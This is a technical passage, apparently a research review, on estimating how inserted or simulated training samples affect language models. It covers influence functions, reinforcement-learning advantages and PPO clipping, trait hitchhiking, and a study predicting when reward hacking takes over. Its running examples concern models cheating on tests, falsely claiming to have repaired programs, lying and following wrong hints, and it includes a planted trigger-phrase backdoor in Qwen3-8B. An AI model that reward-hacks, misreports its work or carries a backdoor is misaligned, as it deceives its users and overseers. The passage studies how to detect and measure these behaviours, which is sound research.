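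Li and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple classifier with a single best setting of its parameters, on 20,000 pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. They chose a model for which they could compute influence exactly so that they could tell mismatch from approximation error. They ranked 1,000 training examples by their influence on each of 1,000 test pictures, changing one part of the specification at a time. As a check, they repeated the comparisons with a small neural network and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

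| Part changed | Rankings compared | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and lead over the strongest wrong answer | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Behaviour | Loss and the answer's raw score | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Intervention | Removal and an extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Intervention | Removal and an extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| Process | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
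| Process | One step and re-optimising | 0.043 | 0.058 |

The last row matters most for insertion estimates. The effect of one step was almost unrelated to the response that influence functions describe, in which the model settles at a new optimum. On FashionMNIST, however, the two rankings shared 38% of the examples in their top 5%, compared with 5% expected by chance, so a one-step ranking may still help to find extreme cases. These models had finished training, and the relation could differ at a checkpoint midway through a run.

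The results for the intervention are less worrying than they look, because an extra weight of 0.1 is large. If the training loss is an average, as it usually is, each of the 20,000 examples has a weight of 0.00005, so an extra 0.1 equals about 2,000 more copies. At a weight of 0.00001, the agreement with removal was 0.980, but the signs matched for only 78% of the examples. The mismatches could come from a shift common to all examples, like the one that g_B causes in an insertion estimate, which would change signs without changing the order.

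On CIFAR-10, the signs of removal and reweighting matched for only 5% and 11% of the examples, far below the 50% expected by chance. This suggests something systematic in the re-optimisation affected the comparison, so the near-zero correlations are weak evidence that the interventions themselves differ so much.

The study's practical tests mainly vary the behaviour measure and the estimator. In one test, the researchers gave wrong labels to 20% of 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and used TracIn to find them. Of the top-ranked tenth of pictures, 54% were mislabelled when the behaviour measure was the loss on a trusted set of pictures, and 83% when it was the right answer's raw score. Removing that tenth and retraining improved test accuracy by 1.1 percentage points with the loss and 3.2 with the raw score. But switching from the loss to the raw score made a method based on influence functions worse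 at finding the bad labels overall.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 5,000 science questions. In 500 of these, a trigger phrase in a certain context came with a wrong answer, and the trained model gave the wrong answer to 81% of new questions with the trigger in that context. They then removed the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest and retrained the model. When TracIn ranked examples by their influence on the answer's raw score, the rate fell to 5%, the same as after removing all the planted examples. When it used the loss averaged over the whole response, the rate fell only to 56% on average, with large differences between seeds. Most of a response is explanation, which dilutes the signal from the answer. The raw score also worked better than the loss in two other models, although in Llama-3.1-8B a plain similarity search found the planted examples better than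 TracIn did.

Li and colleagues recommend that researchers align specifications before comparing methods, try several behaviour measures suited to the task, and, where they can, check the selected examples by removing them and retraining. For a simulated sample, the equivalent check is add-in retraining. They also prove that swapping one behaviour measure for another that always rises and falls with it does not change the exact ranking for a single question. A researcher ranking samples on one question can therefore use either the probability of the answer or its logarithm, but the two may give different rankings when averaged over several questions.

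### Duplicates, contradictions and long examples

Suppose a batch contains "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and three unrelated examples, and m is the log-probability of "Canberra". The model gives Canberra a probability of 0.20, Sydney 0.30 and Melbourne 0.50. For simplicity, assume training adjusts the raw scores of the three answers directly. A step on the true sentence raises Canberra's score in proportion to 0.8 and lowers Sydney's and Melbourne's in proportion to 0.3 and 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a divisor of four, that sentence contributes +0.0245 to m.

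A simulated sentence that names Sydney as the capital contributes only −0.0030. It lowers Canberra's score and raises Sydney's, but it also lowers Melbourne's, which partly offsets the other two changes.

| Change | Sample is a second Canberra sentence | Sample is the Sydney sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Add and rescale | +0.0147 | −0.0073 |
| Add without rescaling | +0.0245 | −0.0030 |
| Replace the Canberra sentence | 0 | −0.0275 |
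| Replace an unrelated example | +0.0245 | −0.0030 |

The duplicate has no effect if it replaces the original, and the same effect as the original if it replaces something unrelated. Within one batch, the linear formula counts both copies in full because it takes both gradients at the same parameters. If the second copy comes in a later batch, the model is already more likely to answer Canberra and learns less from it. Wang, Song and colleagues' measure can give the two copies different scores, but influence functions can't because they use only the final model. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that adding up individual scores overstates the effect of near-duplicates, a problem that grows across a whole dataset.

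Replacing the true sentence with the contradiction changes m by −0.0275, about nine times the effect of adding the contradiction without rescaling. Nearly all of that change comes from losing the true sentence, so reporting it as the influence of the false one would greatly overstate that influence. Adding the false sentence with rescaling also overstates its influence, though by less, because adding any unrelated example would have lowered m by 0.0049 through dilution alone.

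Heo and colleagues also found that similar inputs with different labels can be complementary, meaning that adding both may reduce a target loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. Part of the reason is that the parameter changes they cause partly cancel, which avoids some of the harm of moving too far in one direction. The finding doesn't mean that contradictory data is good for a model.

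The sample's length can change the sign of a result. Suppose that, in the two-parameter example, each real example has 100 tokens and the sample has 1,000. If the code averages over tokens, the added sample has 71% of the weight, so adding it changes m by −0.0057 instead of −0.0016. Replacing the real example with the sample raised m by 0.0040 when all lengths were equal, but now lowers it by 0.0043, because the long sample also takes weight from the other three examples, which were raising m. If a batch has a fixed token budget, the sample would have to displace ten ordinary examples instead of one.

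This choice of average can be a single line of training code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes two otherwise identical runs in which this choice made one model concise and the other rambling. *TAB-PO* (2026) divides by length so that long outputs do not dominate training. Gradient-based attribution methods score a document by the gradient of its mean token loss, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). If the training run averaged over all tokens in the batch, a researcher must multiply that gradient by the document's length to recover the document's actual contribution.

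### Are adding and removing mirror images?

There is a simple argument that adding and removing an example have equal and opposite effects. Both effects are the difference between a model trained with the example and one trained without it, with opposite signs. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) treats the two as equivalent in this sense. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses one influence formula for both, with a weight of −1/n for leaving out one of n training examples and +1/n for adding a new one.

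The argument is sound for a fixed pair of models. But in practice, a researcher has one model and wants to compare removing something from its data with adding something to it. This comparison involves three models, and the symmetry can fail.

A model that predicts the mean of its training data predicts 5 when trained on the numbers 0 and 10. Removing the 10 lowers the prediction by 5, but adding another 10 raises it by only 1.67. An influence function extrapolates from a tiny change in the weight of the 10, so it estimates a change of 2.5 in both directions. The two actual changes are almost equal in size if the data are 999 zeros and one 10, where removing the 10 lowers the prediction by 0.01 and adding another raises it by 0.00998.

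*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects for this. For models such as logistic regression, it divides the influence function's estimate of the effect of removing an example by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, a measure of how much the fitted model depends on that example. In the dataset of two numbers, h is 0.5, so the correction doubles 2.5 to the right answer of 5. For linear regression, the matching correction for adding a copy is to divide by 1 + h, which gives 1.67. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method on image, text and sound classification, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The uncorrected estimates were usually too small, while the corrected ones closely followed the results of refitting. The error can also change which example ranks first. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows a linear regression in which the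 top-scoring point was not the one whose removal had the largest effect.

Curvature in the behaviour measure m is another reason that adding and removing an example don't have equal and opposite effects. Heo and colleagues write each effect as a linear term plus a squared term. Removing the example instead of adding it reverses the sign of the linear term but not the squared one. If the linear term is 0.010 and the squared term is 0.002, adding the example changes m by +0.012 and removing it changes m by −0.008. For a change one tenth as large, the effects are closer in size, at +0.00102 and −0.00098. If the squared term is larger than the linear one, adding and removing the example change m in the same direction.

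The same pattern appears in a single batch even when m is linear. With rescaling, removing the real example with gradient (0.6, 0.2) changes m by +0.0080, and adding a second copy of it changes m by −0.0048. Lowering its weight by 1% changes m by +0.0000602, and raising it by 1% changes m by −0.0000599.

The comparison also has to use the same model on both sides. A model that has trained on an example usually fits it better than one that hasn't, so its gradient on that example is smaller. The effect of leaving out a real cheating transcript is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of adding a similar one to a run that had none, especially if the transcript is unusual enough to have high leverage.

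## Simulated rollouts in reinforcement learning

In pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, a developer can add one example without changing the rest of the data. This is harder in reinforcement learning because the model generates its own training examples. An inserted rollout changes how strongly the model learns from other rollouts in the batch, and the altered model then produces different rollouts for later batches. An insertion estimate can include the first effect but not the second, because it covers only the current batch.

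### The policy gradient and group-relative advantages

In this setting, researchers call the model a policy and write π for the probability it gives to an output. The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. In the basic form of policy-gradient training, a rollout with advantage A contributes the following gradient to the loss:

rollout gradient = −A × ∇ log π(rollout)

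A gradient descent step makes the rollout more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. When A = 1, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training on the rollout's text, with the token losses summed.

The effect of a simulated rollout therefore depends on its reward as well as its text. A cheating transcript that passes the tests may receive a reward above the baseline, in which case inserting it makes cheating more likely. If a monitor catches the cheat and sets the reward to zero, the same text can make cheating less likely. The developer should score the transcript with the run's own reward function instead of choosing a reward by hand.

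Many developers compute the baseline from a group of rollouts on the same prompt. Suppose four rollouts have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25, so the success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has −0.25. Adding a simulated rollout with a reward of 1 raises the mean to 0.4, so the real and simulated successes each have an advantage of 0.6 and each failure has −0.4. The update now reinforces the real success less and discourages the failures more, although the four real rollouts haven't changed.

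The size of these shifts depends on how often the model already succeeds:

| Rewards of the real rollouts | Advantage of the simulated rollout | Each real success | Each real failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 | none | 0 → −0.2 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.75 → 0.6 | −0.25 → −0.4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 → 0.2 | −0.75 → −0.8 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 → 0 | none |

A rewarded cheat has no effect on training if the model always solves the task. The cheat gets the largest advantage when the model always fails, and adding it also makes the model less likely to produce what the four failed rollouts contain. Without the cheat, those rollouts would have had no effect.

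That second effect can be as large as the cheat's own. Suppose all four failures end with the model admitting that it couldn't repair the program, and m is the log-probability of falsely claiming success. Suppose also that an update on the cheat alone, with an advantage of 1, would raise m by 0.010, and that a similar update on any one of the admissions would lower it by 0.010. If the group makes up the whole batch, the original update does nothing because every advantage is zero. With the cheat included, m rises by

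(0.8 × 0.010 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.010) / 5 = 0.0032

Half of this comes from the cheat's gradient and half from making the honest admissions less likely. Inserting that gradient but leaving the other advantages at zero would give 0.0016.

Some methods also rescale the advantages. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO, a popular method for training on tasks with automatically checked answers. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Adding the rewarded rollout changes these to 1.22 and −0.82. In the group of four honest failures, the division multiplies the estimate by 2.5, from 0.0032 to 0.0080.

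The advantages change differently if the simulated rollout replaces a real one. In the group with one success, replacing a failure makes the rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the successes have advantages of 0.5 and the failures −0.5. If the simulated rollout replaces the success, the advantages don't change, and the estimate compares two ways of earning the same reward.

### Rollouts that the model would rarely produce

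The insertion estimate gives the effect that a transcript the model never wrote during the run would have had if it had appeared in a particular batch. It doesn't account for how likely the transcript was to appear. If the model would cheat once in 100,000 rollouts and each batch holds 1,000 rollouts, a cheat appears about once per hundred batches, so the expected effect per batch is about a hundredth of the insertion estimate.

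A run with no cheating still puts an upper limit on the cheating rate. If none of 500,000 comparable rollouts cheats, the rate is probably below 6 in a million, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 rollouts per batch, the expected effect per batch is then less than 0.6% of the insertion estimate. The model can cheat much more often than average on a particular task, so it is better to estimate the rate separately for the kinds of task where the loophole exists.

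A low expected effect can be misleading, because a rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Suppose each appearance in a batch raises the cheat's log-probability by 0.1. Starting from one appearance per hundred batches, the frequency would on average take roughly 500 batches to double, then 250 to double again, then 125, because the cheat is reinforced more often as it becomes more frequent. The growth slows once cheating is common enough to raise the group's mean reward and reduce each cheat's advantage. In a real run, chance would largely decide when the first few cheats appeared.

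Rare text also causes trouble in the training formula. Developers often make several updates on one set of rollouts, and after the first update the model is no longer the one that wrote them. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, corrects for this with an importance ratio, ρ. This is the probability that the current model gives an action, divided by the probability that it had under the model that produced it. As *A Snapshot of Influence* sets out, PPO maximises the average of

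min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, an action with a positive advantage stops contributing once ρ exceeds 1.2, and an action with a negative advantage stops once ρ falls below 0.8. This prevents the model from moving too far on one set of rollouts.

For a simulated rollout, the researcher has to decide which probabilities to use in the denominator of ρ. Using the checkpoint's own probabilities makes every ratio 1 at the first update. The estimate then gives the effect the rollout would have had if the model had produced it, which is usually what the developer wants to know. Using the checkpoint's probabilities is also the only option for a transcript written by a person, because the probability that the person would write that text is unknown.

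If another model wrote the transcript, a researcher could put that model's probabilities in the denominator instead, but this can remove most of the transcript's effect. Suppose the other model gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the model in training gives it 0.005, so the ratio is 0.01. The token's gradient shrinks to a hundredth of its size if the advantage is positive. If the advantage is negative, clipping removes the gradient completely, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that punishing the cheat would have had no effect.

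These ratios also don't correct for how rarely the model would write the whole transcript. If a transcript has 100 tokens and each has a ratio of 0.9, training code that applies the ratios token by token reduces the gradient by only 10%, and no token reaches the clipping limit. But the ratio for the whole transcript is 0.9^100, or about 0.000027, which means the trained model is about 38,000 times less likely to write it than the other model. So the researcher still has to estimate separately how often the trained model would write the transcript.

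Over several updates, clipping affects rare tokens differently from common ones, even when the checkpoint is treated as having generated the simulated rollout. A token with a probability of 0.001 reaches the upper clipping limit when its probability rises to 0.0012, while a token with a probability of 0.5 reaches it at 0.6. An insertion estimate that covers only the first update leaves out this effect. If the run made four updates on each set of rollouts, both copies should make all four, with the simulated rollout in the same place each time.

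### Scoring real rollouts and prompts

Most attribution methods for reinforcement learning score data that the model or its developers actually used, but they also provide much of what a researcher needs to insert a simulated rollout into a real training batch.

The local framework in *A Snapshot of Influence* follows PPO, which in each round collects data with a fixed model and then updates the model on that data. Each record is a single action with its situation, reward, log-probability, a prediction of future reward and an estimated advantage. The framework scores each record with a version of TracIn that covers only that round's updates. The behaviour measure is either the log-probability of a chosen action or a substitute for total reward, calculated by averaging advantage-weighted log-probabilities over the round's data.

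The substitute is necessary because total reward cannot be measured on a fixed test set. A changed model takes different actions and reaches different situations, and returns vary greatly between attempts. Fixing the data at the start of the round gives a steadier measure but ignores situations that only the changed model would reach.

The researchers applied the framework to agents in small games and simulated vehicles. In FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a grid, the most harmful records often paired poor actions with high advantages or good actions with negative advantages. To check these advantages, the researchers continued play many times from the same position and averaged the results. A significant proportion of the harmful records had advantages with the wrong sign. A simulated action added to a PPO batch could have the same problem, because its advantage depends on a learned prediction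 of future reward. If that prediction is poor in unfamiliar situations, it may reverse the sample's effect.

In one driving-simulator study, an agent learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records paired slowing down with a positive advantage, or another action with a negative one, in almost any situation. Later, the influential records came mostly from situations in which the agent was following a car. Near the end, most influence scores were close to zero. Language models may not go through the same stages, but this pattern is a good reason to repeat an insertion estimate at several checkpoints, because a transcript that affects behavior in many situations early on might affect it only in similar ones later.

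Zhu and colleagues score training prompts instead of individual rollouts. They define a prompt's influence on a test question as the dot product of the prompt's policy gradient and the question's. Computing this for the current model would take a lot of compute because every prompt would need many new rollouts, so they generate rollouts once, from the initial model, and reuse them at later checkpoints with importance ratios and no clipping. The reused rollouts are off-policy because they come from an earlier version of the model than the one being trained.

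The method, CROPI, compresses these gradients and compares each prompt's gradient with the average for a small validation set. It then trains on the prompts whose gradients are closest in direction to that average, and repeats the selection at the next stage. In a test with 47,000 mathematics problems and a model of 1.5 billion parameters, CROPI used 10% of the problems at each stage and needed 2.66 times fewer steps than training on all of them. After 500 steps, its average accuracy on the two target tests was 69.5%, about the same as full-data training reached after 1,000. On four other tests, CROPI was slightly behind full-data training after 500 steps (26.4% against 27.0%) and ahead after 1,000 (29.6% against 27.1%). The validation problems came from some of the same tests used to measure accuracy, which could have raised CROPI's scores on the target tests. The speed-up is measured in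 training steps and excludes the work of generating and scoring the stored rollouts.

CROPI's gradient formula could be applied to a simulated rollout if the rollout were generated by a model with known probabilities. But the approximation relies on that model being similar to the current one. The initial model usually is, because the training objective penalises drifting too far from it. A cheating transcript that the current model would almost never write is a much harder case. Like Chang and colleagues' search method, CROPI rescales every gradient to the same length, so its scores give only a ranking.

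### When a rollout changes the data that follow

The analysis so far treats the later data as given. The simplest case where this assumption fails is a bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly chooses between options and sees only the reward of the option it chose.

Suppose a model can cheat or work honestly in each of two rounds. After an ordinary first round, it would cheat in the second with probability 0.6. Inserting a rewarded cheat into the first round raises this probability to 0.8. In the second round, a monitor catches every cheat, and the penalty reduces the model's probability of cheating to zero. If the model works honestly in the second round, its probability of cheating doesn't change.

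Replay, one way to measure the inserted cheat's effect, holds the second round's choice fixed. If the model cheated in that round, it ends at zero with or without the insertion. If it worked honestly, it ends at 0.8 with the insertion and 0.6 without. The original model would have worked honestly with probability 0.4, so the average effect is 0.4 × 0.2, or +0.08.

The other way is to let the altered model make its own choice in the second round. Without the insertion, the expected probability of cheating at the end is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. With it, the model works honestly in the second round only 20% of the time, so the expected probability is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The effect is −0.08, because the inserted cheat makes the model more likely to cheat, get caught and stop.

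*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* also uses a two-step bandit for its case of opposite signs, and shows that the full effect equals the average replay effect plus a correction for the change in which data the model collects. Here the insertion moves a probability of 0.2 from honest second rounds, which end at 0.8, to cheating ones, which end at zero. The correction is therefore −0.16, and adding it to the average replay effect of 0.08 gives the full effect of −0.08.

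More detailed records of the run aren't always enough to calculate the correction. In cases constructed in the paper, two environments give identical results under every possible replay but have different full effects. Replay can show how the model would learn from any fixed sequence of data, but not how a change in the model alters the chance of that sequence occurring.

The researcher can compute the correction if the model affects later data only through its own outputs, which holds when prompts come from a fixed list and the reward function doesn't change. Each recorded sequence is reweighted by a probability ratio, the altered model's probability of producing it divided by the original model's. In the example, the altered model is half as likely to work honestly in the second round, so halving the honest sequence's weight gives 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16, as before. The calculation fails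 if the environment responds to the model in an unknown way, for example if human graders become more suspicious after seeing its cheats. Even in a fixed environment, nearly all the weight can end up on a few sequences, because a long run requires multiplying the ratios for thousands of later rollouts.

According to the paper, the gap is proportional to the square of the learning rate if the learning rate is small enough and the probabilities of the model's actions stay away from zero and one. This suggests that the gap is small for common behaviours when learning is slow, but a cheat with a probability near zero doesn't meet the second condition.

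The paper also uses these distinctions to compare existing methods. A replay-based form of leave-one-out by Shixuan Liu and colleagues follows a rollout record's effect through later rounds but keeps those rounds' data fixed. RFT-Inf estimates how a sample in the dataset affected the final training reward, by retracing the optimisation path or using a proxy for it. Neither method lets the altered model collect entirely new data in later rounds.

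| Method | What it scores | Treatment of later data | Behaviour measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local PPO framework | One record in the current round | Stops at the end of the round | An action's log-probability or a substitute for total reward |
| Replay-based leave-one-out | One rollout record | Repeats the original later rounds | Behaviour after later rounds |
| RFT-Inf | A sample, or one use of it | Retraces the original path or uses a proxy | Final training reward |
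| CROPI | A training prompt | Reweights stored rollouts | Performance on a validation set |
| Insertion estimate | A simulated rollout | Stops after the update | Chosen by the researcher |

One compromise is to let the altered model collect its own data for a limited number of rounds. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* exactly defines a truncated effect in which the change in the model can influence which data arrive for the next L rounds. After that, the data follow the original model's behaviour, while the altered model continues to learn from them. The truncated effect equals the average replay effect when L is zero and the full effect when L covers the rest of the run. The error from stopping early depends on how long the change in the model lasts, how strongly it alters the later data, and how much the outcome varies across data sequences.

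A developer could apply the same idea to a simulated rollout by letting both copies generate their own rollouts for the next few batches. This takes far more compute than one update, especially because the developer would have to average over many repeats to separate the rollout's effect from chance.

### From one rollout to the frequency of a trait

A developer may care more about how often the model cheats, flatters or lies than about one transcript. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) describe changes in such traits with the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to track a trait's average value from one generation to the next.

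Let s be the amount of the trait in an output, and let w be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait, T, then changes by

ΔT = Cov(w, s) + E[w × Δs]

The covariance, called the selection term, is positive if outputs with more of the trait become more likely. The other term is the average change in the score that each of the old model's outputs receives. It is zero if the score depends only on the prompt and the output, as when a false statement gets the same score whichever checkpoint wrote it. It can matter for traits that researchers measure inside the network, because training may change how the model represents a concept.

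Suppose 10% of outputs contain a lie, so s is 1 for those and 0 for the rest. If an update makes each output with a lie 1.2 times as likely, the others must become slightly less likely, and w averages 1. The covariance of w and s is 0.1 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.02, and the share of outputs with a lie rises from 10% to 12%.

Lying outputs become more probable even if the reward function doesn't score lying, as long as they tend to earn more reward for some other reason. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. They first tested it by training a simple policy on 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. A trait was correlated with the quality of an answer but didn't affect its reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

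They then trained a language model with 500 million parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint, which was an answer suggested by another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. To measure how readily the model followed wrong hints, they gave it 512 questions with two different wrong hints and compared how often it picked a given wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer and when it didn't. After 100 updates with hints that were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint. Estimates from the Price equation closely matched the measured changes.

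For traits of this kind, the equation is an algebraic identity, so the close match mainly shows that the estimates from sampled outputs were accurate. It doesn't show that the equation can forecast a trait, because computing w requires the updated model.

The same identity does help with insertion estimates, where both updated models are available. A researcher can sample outputs from the copy trained without the simulated rollout, score them for the trait, and compute each output's probability under both copies. The covariance between the probability ratio and the score estimates how much the rollout changes the trait's frequency. The researcher can reuse these outputs for every simulated rollout instead of generating new text from each updated model.

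The covariance estimate again works poorly for rare behaviour. If the sampled outputs contain no lies, every score is zero and so is the covariance, even if the simulated rollout made lying ten times as likely. Estimating the effect on a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 outputs would require several hundred thousand samples, or a different measure, such as the log-probability of a lie that the researcher supplies.

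On 3 December 2026, Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework with a similar purpose. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it in several reinforcement-learning pipelines and argue that such measurements would give researchers common ground in a debate that now relies mostly on qualitative arguments.

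These methods need a model that has already taken the update. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) instead tries to predict, before a run begins, when reward hacking will take over. For each training prompt, its simulator stores the probabilities that a rollout is correct, hacks the reward or does something else, but it leaves out the network's parameters. At each simulated step, it draws rollouts from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using rules fitted to earlier runs. A hack on one prompt can raise the probability of hacking on others.

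The researchers recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks, with more than 19.3 million rollouts. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hacked. In the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 600-million-parameter model, then predicted the onset for eight unseen training set-ups with a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the set-ups' predicted order had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real order. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up did worse, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onset varied so much from run to run.

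A model's initial rate of hacking poorly predicted when the onset would come. Some models that hacked more at the start reached it later than models that hacked less. Onset also came sooner with more rollouts per prompt and when easy prompts preceded hard ones. When Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose the order of the prompts, real runs went 96.6% longer before hacking took over.

A simulator like this could also include a hypothetical rollout. The researcher would add one hack to the counts for a prompt at some step, run the simulation many times with and without it, and compare how often later rollouts hack. This comparison would include the feedback that an insertion estimate leaves out. But the simulator needs data from earlier runs in which hacking occurred, and it treats all hacks on a prompt as the same, whatever their text. It could estimate whether an early hack would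 make later hacking on programming tasks happen sooner, but not whether a particular transcript would make the model more willing to lie to a user.

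## Whether the effect of one update survives later training

An insertion estimate describes the model just after one update. If the run has 10,000 updates left, the developer probably cares more about the model at the end. In reinforcement learning, the sample can affect which data the model collects later. Even if the later data stay fixed, each further update can shrink, enlarge or redirect the change the sample made.

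### How a small change passes through later updates

One copy of the model trained on the simulated sample and the other didn't, and d is the difference between their parameters. Both copies then train on the same next batch. If their gradients were the same, they would get the same update and d would not change. But their parameters differ, so their gradients differ slightly too.

The Hessian, H, determines by how much. It is a table of the loss's curvatures, with one row and one column for each parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the gradient for the row's parameter changes as the column's parameter rises. For small differences, the two copies' gradients therefore differ by H × d, and under plain gradient descent the next step changes the difference to

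new d ≈ d − η × H × d = (I − ηH) × d

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves d unchanged. Every later step multiplies the difference by another factor of this kind, using that step's learning rate and Hessian.

In the earlier two-parameter example, inserting the sample shifted the parameters by (0.024, −0.022), which changed m by −0.0016. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 0.1 along the first parameter. That parameter is 0.024 higher in the copy with the sample, so its gradient there is higher by 0.1 × 0.024 = 0.0024. With a learning rate of 0.1, the next step lowers the parameter by an extra 0.00024, which removes 1% of the difference. If the curvature along the second parameter is 0.001, each step removes only 0.01% of the difference in that parameter.

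If each later step shrinks the original change by 1%, about 0.004% of it remains after 1,000 steps (0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004). At 0.01% per step, about 90% remains.

| Later steps | Difference in first parameter | Difference in second parameter | Effect on m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.024 | −0.022 | −0.0016 |
| 100 | 0.0088 | −0.0218 | −0.0061 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | −0.0199 | −0.0080 |
| 10,000 | 0 | −0.0081 | −0.0032 |

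Both differences shrink throughout, yet the effect on m is five times as large after 1,000 steps as it was at the start. Initially, the change in the first parameter raised m by 0.0072 and the change in the second lowered it by 0.0088, so the two effects nearly cancelled. Once the first effect had faded, it no longer offset the second. If the two curvatures were swapped, m would be 0.0065 higher after 1,000 steps, and the insertion estimate would have the wrong sign for the later model.

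In a real network, the parameters also affect one another's gradients. But the Hessian still has directions, each a fixed combination of parameters, along which it multiplies a change by a single number. While the Hessian stays roughly constant, the change along each direction shrinks separately, as in the table.

Moving the parameters along a high-curvature direction quickly raises the loss, so later batches soon undo the change, but they barely undo changes along flat directions. A sample's effect should therefore last longest on behaviour that the later data rarely exercise. If a transcript slightly worsened the model's grammar, nearly every later batch would help correct the damage, whereas few might correct a change in how the model reports failed repairs.

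The shrinkage per step is the learning rate times the curvature, so it also depends on the learning rate schedule. Most developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, so a sample inserted late has a smaller immediate effect, but the remaining steps also erase less of it. With Adam, the shrinkage also depends on how the optimizer scales each parameter's update, and the running mean of gradients keeps adding part of the sample's gradient to the updates for several steps.

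A change grows where the loss curves downward, because the factor there is greater than 1. A factor of 1.005 enlarges a change about 147 times in 1,000 steps. A change also grows if the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2, but then its sign flips at every step. Either kind of growth soon makes the two copies too different for the formula to hold.

### One row of text in a pre-training run

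Speck and Shepard measured persistence directly in their pairs of GPT-2 runs, which differed in one row of one batch. They wrote the inserted passages themselves and trained every model to the end, so their study is a rare test of hypothetical examples by full training. They replaced the row at step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate had just reached its peak.

Each of the three passages was 194 tokens long. One described Jimmie Nicol, a drummer who stood in for Ringo Starr on a Beatles tour in 1964, and whose full name occurs four times in the training data. Another described Gizmo Harrington, an invented session pianist whose name never occurs there. The third was a string of random characters. Testing each passage with eight seeds gave 24 comparisons with unaltered runs.

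Speck and Shepard matched the two prose passages to within 0.14% by how much each changed the batch gradient. Otherwise, one passage might have had a larger effect merely because it changed the gradient more. The random characters changed the gradient about 10% more than the prose did, and in a somewhat different direction.

To measure what the model learned, they compared two runs from the same seed that had each seen a different prose passage. Both runs had also seen about 800 tokens of new surrounding text, so comparing either with the unaltered run would have mixed the effect of that text with the passage's. The table shows how much lower the loss per token on a passage was, on average, for the run that had seen it.

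| | Just before insertion | 50 steps later | End of training | Smallest effect they could reliably detect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pianist | 0 | 0.039 | 0.0095 | 0.025 |
| Real drummer | 0 | 0.044 | −0.0093 | 0.079 |

An advantage of 0.039 after 50 steps means that the model gave each token about 4% more probability on average. The advantage appeared with all eight seeds for both passages. At the end of training, it was not distinguishable from zero for either passage.

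For the invented pianist, this is good evidence of fading, because the experiment would very probably have detected an effect that had kept its full size. It could still have missed the effect even if more than half of it remained. For the real drummer, the smallest reliably detectable effect was larger than the original advantage, so the final measurement cannot show that the model lost anything. Speck and Shepard added these measurements after planning the study and describe them as exploratory.

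The parameters, by contrast, moved further apart. Fifty steps after the invented passage was inserted, the straight-line distance between the altered and unaltered models was 1.38. By the end of the run it was 236.9, about 170 times as large, whereas shrinkage alone would have brought the models closer together. Most of this separation had happened by the middle of the run. The final distance was 44% of the typical distance between two runs with different seeds.

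This growth barely depended on the passage's content. The distances for real prose, invented prose and random characters stayed within 2% of one another at every checkpoint. The difference in training loss between altered and unaltered runs also followed a similar course for all three. Ten steps after the insertion, it had fallen to about 0.00007. It rose to around 0.01 within the next hundred steps, then declined to about 0.0015.

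The distance also did not mean that the models had become very different in function. Speck and Shepard blended the weights of pairs of finished models in varying proportions and measured how far the loss rose above a straight line between the two models' losses. The rise averaged 0.15 for an altered run and its unaltered partner, compared with 4.93 for runs with different seeds. They had planned to compare the real and invented passages on this measure, and the difference was 0.007, well below the 0.032 they could reliably detect.

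Continuing to train both copies after an insertion estimate will produce the same drift. The largest difference Speck and Shepard found between altered and unaltered runs at the end of training was 0.052, on a passage that was not in those runs' training data. A researcher could easily have mistaken this difference for an effect of the inserted text. A good precaution is to train another copy on a control text that changes the batch gradient by a similar amount, and to count only the difference between the sample's result and the control's.

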